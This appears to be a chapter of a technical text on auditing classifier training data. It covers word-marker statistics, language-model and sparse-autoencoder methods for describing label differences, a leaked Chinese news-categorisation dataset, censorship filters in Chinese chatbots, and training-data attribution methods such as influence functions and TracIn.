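The auditor should first establish what the builders used the data for. The classifier learned from the training examples. Builders use test examples only to measure its performance, and they sometimes choose unusually hard ones. In records from daily operation, the labels may be an existing classifier's output rather than anyone's judgement. Column names, dates and scores stored next to the labels can help distinguish these uses. Someone working from a leaked dataset, such as the Chinese one with 38 categories of news, may have little other evidence.

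What a label means also depends on who assigned it and what instructions they had. "Not sensitive" can mean that annotators considered a text harmless, that they disagreed about it, or that it falls outside this classifier's task. For example, a request for help with an assassination is a negative example in Anthropic's chemical weapons data. If the dataset includes each annotator's answers, the auditor can recompute the labels using a different rule for combining them and see which ones change.

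The auditor can then remove duplicates and count the examples by category, source, language, date and author. Counts can show that a broad label mostly covers one kind of content. In X-Sensitive, for example, most of the tweets labeled "sensitive" contain profanity. Counts can also show that a label coincides with another attribute, such as source. In CensorshipDetector's training data, all the positives come from one website and all the negatives from another, so further reading can't establish which difference between the websites the classifier learned.

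An auditor can compare positives with negatives by reading a random sample of each. The negatives deserve as much attention as the positives. In the two-feature drugs example, adding a recipe as a negative changed what the classifier flagged, although the positives stayed the same.

Near-miss pairs, which are similar examples with opposite labels, are especially informative. The auditor can use embeddings to find the negative most similar to each positive example and read the two side by side. If dealers' advertisements are positive and news reports quoting them are negative, the labels depend on something other than drug vocabulary. If two nearly identical advertisements have opposite labels, either an annotator made a mistake or the decision depended on information outside the text, such as who posted it. If the positives have no close negatives, the classifier could have fitted its labels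 using vocabulary alone.

The last step is to go through the stated policy clause by clause and count the examples that illustrate each one. For the drugs classifier, with 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives, the invented result might be:

| Clause in the policy | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Flag advertisements for illegal drugs | 940 | 0 |
| Flag instructions for making them | 60 | 0 |
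| Allow news reports | 0 | 210 |
| Allow medical information | 0 | 3 |
| Allow requests for help with addiction | 0 | 0 |

The other 8,787 negatives have nothing to do with drugs. The auditor can predict that the classifier handles news reports fairly well. It is much less certain how the classifier treats posts asking for help with addiction, because they mention drugs and no example shows that the platform allows such posts.

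### Words that mark a category

Auditors often start with word counts because 10,000 posts are too many to read closely. Suppose "police" occurs in 60 of the 1,000 flagged posts and 540 of the 9,000 unflagged ones. That is 6% of each group, so knowing that a post contains the word doesn't make either label more likely. An auditor who reads only the flagged posts will see the word often and may take it for a sign of the category. One who compares the raw counts may draw the opposite conclusion, because the word occurs in nine times as many unflagged posts.

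Political scientists face the same problem when they look for words that distinguish two parties. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared Democratic and Republican speeches about abortion in the US Senate. By raw counts, the most "Republican" words were "the", "of" and "and", because Republicans had spoken more. Comparing proportions brought out some meaningful words, but very common ones still dominated the lists. Deleting common words such as pronouns and articles is a poor fix because it would also remove "her", which almost certainly has political content in a debate about abortion.

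Their solution was to compare log-odds and allow for chance. As adapted to count posts instead of individual uses of a word, the measure is

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₀ + a) / (n₀ + A − y₀ − a)]

z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₀ + a)]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged posts, and y₁ and y₀ are the numbers that contain the word. The auditor in effect adds A imaginary posts to each group, a of which contain the word, with a based on how common the word is in some larger collection. These added posts keep a word that is missing from one group from getting an infinite score. The difference in log-odds is δ, and z is δ divided by its estimated standard error, so a word with little evidence behind it gets a z near 0.

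The table adds two more words to the example. It uses 100 imaginary posts per group and takes each word's frequency from the whole dataset.

| Word | Flagged posts containing it | Unflagged posts containing it | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "police" | 60 | 540 | 0 | 0 |
| "gram" | 60 | 60 | 2.16 | 12.0 |
| A village's name | 2 | 0 | 6.73 | 0.9 |

"Gram" is a strong marker of flagged posts. The village's name has a much higher δ, but that figure is based on only two posts, and its z could easily be due to chance. The mutual-information ranking that exposed the problem with the football dataset would rank the village's name above "gram" unless the auditor excluded rare words. Free software such as Silge and Schnoebelen's *tidylo* computes a version of the weighted measure.

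When an auditor compares 10,000 words, several hundred could have a z above 2 or below −2 by chance, so only values much further from zero deserve attention. Word lists also leave out what the texts say about a subject. In one study of the US Congress, "oil companies" was a phrase typical of Democrats, but an auditor can't tell from the phrase alone whether they were praising the companies or attacking them.

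### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can describe such a difference in a sentence. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built a system with a proposer and a verifier. The proposer, a version of the early OpenAI language model GPT-3, read five texts from each group and completed a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". The researchers repeated this with different samples to get 60 candidate descriptions.

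The verifier, another language model, then checked each candidate description on 400 random pairs of texts, with one text from each group. For the description "is more positive", it picked the more positive text. A description's score is roughly the share of pairs in which the verifier picked the text from the right group, so a useless description scores about 0.5. The system returned the five descriptions with the highest scores.

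A method succeeded on a dataset if at least one of its five descriptions was close to one written by people. Across 54 labelled datasets, a smaller version of GPT-3 succeeded on 7% with no verifier and no special training. Adding the verifier raised the success rate to about 31%, fine-tuning the proposer raised it to 61%, and using a larger proposer raised it to 76%. Checking the candidates helped a lot because a model that has seen only ten texts often describes a quirk of those ten.

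Sometimes the system's description of a dataset was better than the official one. Researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the "objective" sentences as film plot summaries and the "subjective" ones as quotations from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and confirmed that the sentences came from those sources. A classifier trained on SUBJ could therefore succeed by recognising plot summaries, and several later papers had used the dataset without noting this.

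For a dataset of spam text messages, the system reported that spam contained more links. The researchers took a classifier that was 99% accurate on this dataset and gave it ten of their own messages about research, all containing links. It classified all ten as spam, but none once the links were removed. Ten messages are a small test, but the researchers probably would not have thought to run it without the system's description.

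The verifier was unreliable at detecting links, which a simple program can do perfectly, so an auditor should use ordinary code to check any description that code can check. People disagree about which texts fit other descriptions, such as "is offensive". A short description may also capture only one of several differences between the groups.

An auditor should also test candidate descriptions on texts that weren't used to propose them. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) uses half of each collection, which averages about 17,000 texts, to propose descriptions and the other half to validate them. The user also states a goal, such as finding a drug's side effects, so that the system ignores true but irrelevant differences.

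### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A proposer that reads a few texts at a time can miss a pattern that appears in only 1% of the dataset. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that uses the whole dataset to find candidate hypotheses. It begins with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that converts each text's embedding into a list of features, most of them zero. The network learns by rebuilding the embedding from the nonzero features. Because each text has only a few of these, individual features often correspond to ideas that people recognise, such as "mentions food poisoning".

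The labels are first used in the next step, when a regression selects the features that best predict them. A language model then compares texts in which a selected feature is strong with texts in which it is absent, and describes the difference.

A feature may predict the label well but have a poor description. The researchers proved a limit on how much this can cost. Let S be the difference between the average label of texts with a feature and that of texts without it. If labels lie between 0 and 1, then

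S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ (unrelated to the δ in the word measure) is 1 minus the description's precision or recall, whichever is lower, divided by a number that is close to 1 for rare features. Suppose 75% of posts with a feature are flagged, against 5% of the others, so S is 0.70. If the description matches the feature with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80, δ is a little over 0.20, and posts that fit the description must be flagged at a rate nearly 50 percentage points higher than the rest. The auditor can therefore measure the two sources of error separately.

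One experiment closely resembled an audit. The researchers labelled Wikipedia articles positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then used HypotheSAEs to infer the topics from the labels. It recovered two exactly, but its descriptions of the other three were slightly too narrow or too broad. For example, it described one topic as roads in New York State when the topic was roads throughout the north-eastern United States. An auditor who relied on that description would wrongly expect an article about a road in Vermont to have a negative label.

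*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* also reports tests on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. Of the method's 60 descriptions, 45 helped to predict the labels of new texts even after the researchers controlled for the other descriptions, compared with 20 to 24 for three rival methods. For the speeches, the method produced the description "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", which resolves the ambiguity of the two-word phrase. Analysing 114,000 speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, so an auditor could afford to use the method.

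Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody has listed, and less useful for acting on known ones. An auditor who already suspects a problem with codeine leaflets can search for them. When the data comes from several sources, comparing positives and negatives within each source also helps, because a pattern in a small source can disappear when the sources are pooled. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the feature-selection step to account for such known differences.

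### Recovering rules from people's choices

Developers train chatbots partly on *preference data*, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Like a content label, each choice records a decision without the reason for it. Researchers have developed methods for recovering the implicit rules behind these choices, and their results show how far an auditor can trust rules inferred this way.

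*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that tries to compress a dataset of people's choices between pairs of outputs into a short list of written rules, called a constitution. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes rules that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies every remaining rule to the pairs, and the software discards rules that are wrong more often than right or that apply to less than 10% of the data. The test of the final list is how well a language model can use it to predict people's choices.

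Language models already share many human preferences, which complicates this test. On ordinary data, GPT-4o predicted people's choices about as well without the rules as with them, so its accuracy was no evidence that the rules were right. The researchers therefore reversed all the choices in a dataset. With rules recovered from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the choices in new reversed pairs, compared with 27% without rules. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules, apparently because it could not set aside its usual preferences.

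The method can also expose preferences that nobody intended. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, a rule favouring "overly lengthy" answers matched 57% of the choices it applied to. The visitors probably weren't trying to reward excessive length. Findeis and colleagues point out that a rule can fit people's choices without being the one they followed, and that very different lists of rules can fit equally well.

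A list of rules also leaves open what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied the same lists in two ways: a language model read the whole list and chose an answer, or each rule counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two procedures agreed on only 73% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Different language models applying the same rule agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. Rewriting vague rules raised agreement between the two procedures to 78%, but the language model's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%. An auditor who reports a recovered rule should include examples of how it applies, since the wording alone doesn't determine the decisions.

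Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapted the sparse autoencoder to preference data. They trained it on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair, using 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for any pair. They estimated how each feature affects an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. Across five datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned language model. A few dozen short phrases could therefore describe most, but far from all, of what makes the choices predictable.

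The researchers distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences people express in it. If the two answers in every pair have equally religious outlooks, people's choices can't reveal a preference about religion. Similarly, the drugs data has no posts about addiction, so it contains no decisions about them.

On Chatbot Arena, the strongest preference was against refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points, and the rejected refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests. To see whether this pattern affected training, the researchers trained a model to predict the choices and tested it on a separate safety benchmark. It picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. After they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model,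 it was right 46.2% of the time, and its other scores hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the examples they had identified changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

An auditor can describe a pattern in the training data correctly and still misread its cause. In another dataset, annotators were 34 percentage points less likely to choose answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators' politics doesn't suggest that they were indifferent to the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the subject when someone asks about it.

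Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference against refusals but tended to find broader principles, so an auditor could reasonably use both methods. Repeating the analysis with another random seed is also sensible. The researchers found similar features when they retrained the autoencoder this way on one dataset, but *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites research in which different seeds often produced different features.

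### What the data leaves out

More than one rule can fit the training labels, so even a perfect description of the labels may not describe the classifier. In the drugs example without the recipe, "flag instructions" and "flag drug instructions" both fit every label. An auditor can write down several rules that fit and look for inputs on which they disagree. These two disagree on a recipe, so a recipe belongs in the later test of the model.

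The base model's earlier training is also missing from the dataset. An auditor could not have predicted from Anthropic's training examples which version of its language model would make the best classifier. Choices about the training procedure can be just as hard to see. Cen and Alur (2024) recall in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that Facebook's news feed algorithm once weighted emotional reactions five times as heavily as likes. Someone who saw only the records of reactions and likes would not have known this.

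An auditor often has only part of the data. In a random sample of 500 examples from a set of 100,000, a kind of post that makes up 0.1% of the set has about a 61% chance of not appearing. Sampling loses an even larger share of near-miss pairs, because both examples must be drawn. If a dataset contains 1,000 such pairs and the auditor receives a random tenth of the examples, only about ten pairs will be complete. A sample chosen by the company may be even less representative. An auditor who has read the whole dataset can therefore report that it contains no addiction posts, but finding none in a small sample is only weak evidence of this.

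### What access auditors get

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design and the trained model. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to submit inputs to the trained model and see its outputs, because only the trained model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves. Training data alone is only suggestive. That ranking seems right for finding out what a classifier flags, but the training data is valuable for deciding which inputs to submit. Thousands of random posts might not include one request for help with addiction, but an auditor who had read the table of policy clauses would know to test one.

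The law often limits what companies must hand over. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large platforms and gives some researchers access to data, but auditors must protect confidential information. California's privacy law requires some businesses to assess the risks of their data processing, but doesn't require them to reveal trade secrets in the assessment. Journalists and other auditors who work without a company's cooperation usually get much less, and may have to rely on published datasets, leaks and tests of the system's public version.

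## What did a leaked Chinese dataset show about what its builders wanted flagged?

Marc Hofer, a researcher who publishes the newsletter NetAskari, found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company. In March 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch and the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, each published an analysis of part of it. TechCrunch presented the data as examples for a system that flags sensitive content. The China Media Project described it as news articles that a language model had yet to sort. Whether an article in the data is evidence of what the builders wanted flagged depends on which description is right.

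### What was on the server

According to China Media Project, the articles date from roughly February to December 2024. They range from official announcements in state media to sensational opinion pieces by independent writers. Each comes with the same instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. The stated goal is to "filter the information for use in public opinion monitoring services".

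The categories include sport and culture, but the builders marked only military matters, social developments and current affairs as highest priority. They describe social developments as covering "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies". The only explicit example in the scheme is Taiwan's political situation, which they list under current affairs.

Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives the dataset's size as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. If each item is an article and its instruction, with about 10 kilobytes of text, all 133,000 would total about 1.3 gigabytes, less than 0.5% of the dataset. The rest could be more articles, images, duplicates or logs, so a pattern in the 133,000 items may not hold for the whole database.

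Nobody has publicly established who built the dataset. The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu was the source, although its article later refers to "Baidu's dataset". Baidu is a plausible candidate because, according to an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study reported by ABC 17 News, it sells content moderation tools. But a company can host a customer's data, and there are many possible customers. German Marshall Fund (2026) describes public opinion monitoring as a large for-profit industry with close ties to the party-state.

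The China Media Project traces that industry to 2007, when online anger over slave labour at brick kilns in Shanxi province spread faster than the state could control it. State media, private companies and universities then set up monitoring centres. By 2013, local governments made up 57% of the industry's clients, and other clients included companies protecting their brands, so the leaked instruction could have served a national regulator, a county government or a manufacturer.

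### Flagged examples or unsorted articles?

Apostol (2025), in *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, summarises TechCrunch's analysis as covering "133,000 flagged examples". The academic paper *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) similarly cites the leak as revealing that China has developed a system to detect and label politically sensitive content.

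If the items are flagged examples, each one shows something the builders wanted the system to catch, but if they are unsorted articles, an item's presence shows only that someone collected it and wanted to know its subject. Treating every item as flagged would repeat a weakness of CensorshipDetector, whose "censored" label recorded only which encyclopedia an article came from.

The sport and culture categories favour the China Media Project's description, because builders sorting a mixed stream of news would need somewhere to put a football report. Builders who had already picked out the sensitive articles would have little use for a sport category unless they considered sport sensitive.

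The China Media Project's account also leaves the source of the labels unclear. It describes articles that still need labels, yet it reports which categories particular articles appeared under. Some of the data may have come with labels, or the researchers may have produced them, since they tried the instruction on Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot, and got back one of the 38 categories. If the researchers did produce the labels this way, the labels show how Ernie Bot applied the scheme, and the builders may have used a different model.

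Labels would still not prove that anyone trained a classifier on them. The builders could have had the language model sort incoming articles directly, using the instruction as its written policy. Or they could have used its answers to train a smaller, cheaper classifier, as researchers did with posts designed to provoke anger. The phrase "data annotator" suggests training, because data annotation usually means preparing examples for a model. But this is weak evidence, because people often begin a prompt by giving the model a professional role.

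Global Voices quotes Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that a language model "trained on such instructions" would make state information control more efficient and more fine-grained. No published account identifies such a model.

### Two accounts of the instruction

TechCrunch reported that the database was meant for "public opinion work", while the China Media Project's translation refers to "public opinion monitoring services". Both may come from the same Chinese phrase, since the China Media Project mentions the term *yuqing yewu*, and *yewu* can mean either business or work. In English, however, "public opinion work" suggests state propaganda and censorship, while "monitoring services" suggests a commercial product.

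ChinaFile's *Message Control* gives an example of the commercial kind. The company Warming High-Tech had been tracking online mentions of Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumors" about COVID-19. Within hours of the announcement of Li's death in February 2020, the company was drafting a document about the public reaction. Clients use work like this to learn what people are saying, then decide whether to delete posts, answer them or do nothing.

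The two accounts also describe the model's task differently. Apostol's summary of TechCrunch says the model scans for sensitive subjects, including political satire, corruption, labour disputes, rural poverty and environmental scandals, while the China Media Project says it sorts every article by subject. The descriptions are compatible if the builders treated the three priority categories as sensitive, because labour disputes, poverty and environmental scandals all fit under "social developments".

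Satire is harder to categorize because it is a way of writing about almost any subject. If the instruction names satire, the builders wanted the model to judge how an article treats its subject as well as what the subject is. The China Media Project doesn't mention satire, but it analysed only a small portion of the data and may have seen a different version of the instruction.

"Highest priority" is also ambiguous. It could mean that someone should read these articles first, or that the model, which has to pick one category, should choose the military one whenever it fits. Under the second reading, a report on a football match between army units would be classed as military rather than "sport". Either way, the builders didn't want to miss military news, but neither reading implies that they wanted it removed.

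### Taiwan, the military and corruption

TechCrunch counted more than 15,000 appearances of the word "Taiwan", but the count alone can't show that the builders were looking for the subject. Taiwan inaugurated a new president in May 2024, and China held large military exercises around the island that May and again in October, so any collection of Chinese news from those months would mention it often. The log-odds comparison needs the word's frequency in the priority categories and in the other articles, or at least in ordinary news from the same period.

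The word count also doesn't show how many articles mention Taiwan. The 15,000 appearances could come from 15,000 articles (about 11% of the items) or from 1,500 articles that use the word ten times each (about 1%). The instruction that accompanies every article mentions Taiwan too, so a search that included the instructions would have found the word at least 133,000 times. TechCrunch presumably left the instructions out or searched a smaller part of the data.

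The wording of the instruction is much better evidence than the count, because Taiwan is the only explicit example the builders gave across 38 categories. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites separate research that found extensive restrictions on the subject in Chinese language models. It is reasonable to conclude that the builders cared about Taiwan, but the example doesn't show which opinions about Taiwan they objected to, if any. One article in the dataset argued that the United States was reconsidering its use of Taiwan as a tool to suppress China, an argument close to Beijing's position. That article has since disappeared from the web, for unknown reasons.

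Military news in the dataset is similarly mixed. It includes a bulletin from a state media campaign about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers on their Himalayan border, and a since-deleted article that called the region around North Korea a "powder keg". Both belong in the military category because it is defined by subject, regardless of the writer's attitude. A classifier that learned to reproduce these labels could find military news but not separate the state's own publicity from reports the state dislikes.

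Favourable articles don't rule out censorship, however, because Chinese systems sometimes block favourable content too. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes how Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked a video of the Communist Party's 105th anniversary ceremony for a suspected violation of national policies.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested a related pattern in chatbots. They wrote 216 political requests that varied by setting (China, a foreign democracy or an invented place), by whether the user wanted help organising people or only expressing an opinion, and by whether the user supported or opposed the government. Versions set in different places differed only in the names of two cities and the word for the government.

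Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. Organising people raised refusals more than opposing the government did, and it did so even when the planned activity was peaceful and pro-government. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors leave much criticism online but remove posts that could help people act together. Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, and a chatbot's refusals are only indirect evidence about a system for sorting news.

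If the builders of the leaked dataset wanted to find content that could bring people together, subject categories were poorly suited to the task. A call to join a demonstration and a report on a doctor jailed for fraudulent diagnoses could both count as "social developments". The builders could have asked a model to separate organising from criticism, since the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study could do so when asked to classify requests. But none of the categories that the China Media Project describes makes that distinction. A system that deleted only dangerous posts would therefore have needed another step after sorting by subject.

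Articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both "social developments" and "current affairs". This inconsistency would blur the boundary between the two categories for a classifier with 38 outputs, but it would make no difference to a system that only separated priority articles from the rest, because both are priority categories. The articles are also poor evidence that the builders wanted to suppress accusations of corruption, since courts had already sentenced these officials and the party publicises many such cases itself.

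### How Chinese AI services filter content

The China Media Project and Global Voices both treat the leak as a sign that language models are taking over work once done with keyword searches and human reviewers. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), a study from the same month, found that some of China's newest AI products still relied on older methods. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, including Xiao Qiang, asked five chatbots 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's servers to see when a filter outside the language model stopped a question, a web search or an answer.

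| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The figures are the share of questions each service blocked at least once. Every question a service blocked before answering contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself, much as in traditional keyword censorship. These filters were also very consistent. Qwen blocked 33 questions on arrival, each on all five attempts. Filters on the answers were less predictable. Ablove and colleagues found 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer at least once, but only 29 in which it did so every time, probably because a language model words its answers differently on each attempt. DeepSeek regularly blocked its own answer to "Who is the leader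 of China?", apparently because the answer contained the name Xi Jinping.

All five companies operate under the same national rules, yet in Simplified Chinese their filters blocked from 6% to 76% of the same questions. Some of the gap may come from models trained to refuse or evade, which the study did not measure, but the companies clearly implement the rules differently. So if Baidu wrote the leaked dataset's 38 categories, they could reflect its own choices more than any list the state supplied.

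Qwen used tags that closely resemble the leaked categories. It attached tags such as "Politics" and "Censorship" to questions after answering them. A service can evidently label content as political without blocking it.

Human reviewers also still check content. ChinaFile's *‘Survival Comes First’* (2025), published in the same month as the analyses of the leak, reported that China had tens of thousands of online content moderators and that their number was growing. A researcher interviewed in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) said that technology companies employ thousands of reviewers to catch new memes and feed them back into the AI. A reviewer's decision to remove a post shows what a company wants flagged much more directly than a label that gives the post's subject.

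### What evidence would settle the rest

We can conclude from the leak, with some confidence, that someone prepared Chinese news from 2024 for sorting by subject, intended the results for public opinion monitoring, gave priority to three broad subjects and singled out Taiwan. It would take more evidence to show that the articles were already flagged, that the builders trained a classifier on them, or that the state ordered the categories.

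The complete instruction would show whether it mentions satire and what "highest priority" means. Stored model outputs would separate the builders' labels from any that journalists produced later. A training script or a saved model would be good evidence of a trained classifier. Logs of what happened to priority articles could show whether the system sends alerts or deletes the articles. Contracts or correspondence might identify the client.

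An investigator could also check which articles are no longer online. If 20% of the articles on social developments had disappeared but only 2% of those on sport, an article's category would at least be related to its removal. This difference would not prove that the builders' system removed the articles, because writers delete their own work and the authorities have other ways of ordering deletions.

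Records that pair content with a decision provide more direct evidence. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek was asked about 646 sensitive topics, it answered some of the questions only with the error message "Content Exists Risk", which ties a refusal to a particular question. Human Rights in China points to 718 leaked government directives that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020, published by the website China Digital Times. They detail what the platform had to control, but they cover only one company and end four years before the articles in the leaked dataset.

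## Which training examples does a decision depend on?

The most direct way to find out whether a decision depends on a training example is to delete that example, train the classifier again and see whether the decision changes. This is called *leave-one-out retraining*. The maximum-margin drugs classifier has only four training examples, so we can do this by hand. The table gives the score of each kind of post after each deletion, and the classifier flags posts that score above 0.

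| Deleted example | w | b | Weather post | News report | Recipe | Drug instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2,2) | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Weather post | (2,2) | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| News report | (2,0) | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Recipe | (0,2) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting the recipe from the training set makes the classifier flag recipes, and deleting the news report makes it flag news reports. Deleting the weather post, which is far from the boundary, changes nothing. An example can matter for one decision and not another, since deleting the recipe leaves the news report's score at −1.

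This method takes too long on real training sets. Retraining O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter once for each of its 198,184 training documents, at an hour per run, would take more than 22 years.

Randomness in training is another obstacle. Gomez and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can reverse some decisions, so if a decision changes after one example is deleted, the change may be due to chance. An auditor would have to train several classifiers with the example and several without it. *f-INE* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test of whether the example's effect can be distinguished from the randomness of training.

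### Estimating influence without retraining

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of a deletion from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them decades ago, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Suppose training gave slightly more weight to an example z. The loss on another input z′ would then change at the rate

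I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which lists how much that loss changes with each model weight. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix describing how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Deleting z from a training set of n examples changes the loss on z′ by about −I(z, z′)/n.

In the formula, the gradient on z gives the direction in which z pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where moving the weights has little effect on the loss on the other examples. The gradient on z′ then gives the effect of that change on the decision about z′.

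For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the formula's predictions closely matched the results of retraining. They also showed that similarity alone is not enough to predict a training example's effect. Some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, although a simple similarity measure would have counted them as helpful.

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is generally true of neural networks. For a model with 100 million weights, the Hessian has 10 quadrillion entries, so researchers use approximations that don't require computing it in full.

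*TracIn* does without the Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, started from the idea of adding up how far the loss on z′ falls each time training uses z. For small steps, each fall is roughly the step size multiplied by the dot product of the two gradients. In practice, one computes this at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

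TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z; θₖ) · ∇L(z′; θₖ)

where θₖ is the set of weights at checkpoint k and ηₖ is the step size. A positive score means that training on z made the model's answer on z′ fit its label better.

In the drugs formula, the gradient of the logistic loss is (p − t)(x₁, x₂, 1). The table shows how much each training example contributes to the correct classification of the recipe at two checkpoints, with a step size of 1:

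| Training example | All weights at 0 | w = (2,2), b = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.50 | 0.145 |
| News report | 0.25 | 0.072 |
| Weather post | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| Drug instructions | −0.50 | −0.145 |

TracIn gives the weather post a positive score because the post lowers b early in training, which also lowers the classifier's score for the recipe. Yet deleting the post would not move the maximum-margin boundary, because the other examples would have lowered b anyway. TracIn therefore describes how training reached its result, not what would have happened without the example, which is what leave-one-out measures.

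*Datamodels*, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2022, rely on actual retraining. One trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a formula that predicts the output on z′ from the examples each subset S contained:

f(S) ≈ β₀ + Σᵢ∈S βᵢ

The number βᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. *TRAK*, which followed in 2023, avoids most of the retraining by treating the network as a linear model near its final weights. Its score for example i is

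φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is a compressed gradient of the model's output, Φ stacks these gradients for the whole training set, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's label. TRAK usually averages the result over several models. The formula resembles that of influence functions, with a matrix between two gradients.

Researchers can test any of these methods by comparing its predictions with the results of retraining models on random subsets of the training data. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even this check takes hundreds of retrainings, which is infeasible for large language models. Most evidence about large models therefore comes from more practical tests, such as whether a method can find examples that researchers planted in the training data.

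### Veiled insults in a toxicity classifier

Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, used attribution to find out why a classifier missed veiled insults, which contain no crude words. They trained a copy of Perspective, Google's toxicity service, on Perspective's decisions. The training set contained 2,000 openly offensive posts labelled toxic and 10,000 posts labelled non-toxic, 2,000 of which were veiled insults that Perspective had missed. The copy caught only 1.2% of the veiled insults in a test set.

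The researchers then computed which training examples had pushed the copy towards the wrong answer on 100 other veiled insults. They checked the 2,000 highest-ranked examples, corrected the wrong labels among them and retrained.

| Ranking method | Veiled insults among the top 2,000 | Recall on veiled insults after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 400 | not tested |
| Similar embeddings | 570 | 16.9% |
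| High training loss | 775 | 26.7% |
| Influence functions | 806 | 28.0% |
| TracIn | 961 | 37.5% |
| Correcting all 2,000 insults | | 76.0% |

TracIn was clearly the best method, but influence functions barely outperformed training loss, which doesn't use the 100 insults. The TracIn corrections only slightly reduced the share of harmless posts that the classifier passed, from 99.6% to 97.6%. When the researchers reversed all 2,000 labels without checking them, recall rose to 51.1%, but the classifier flagged about one harmless post in eight.

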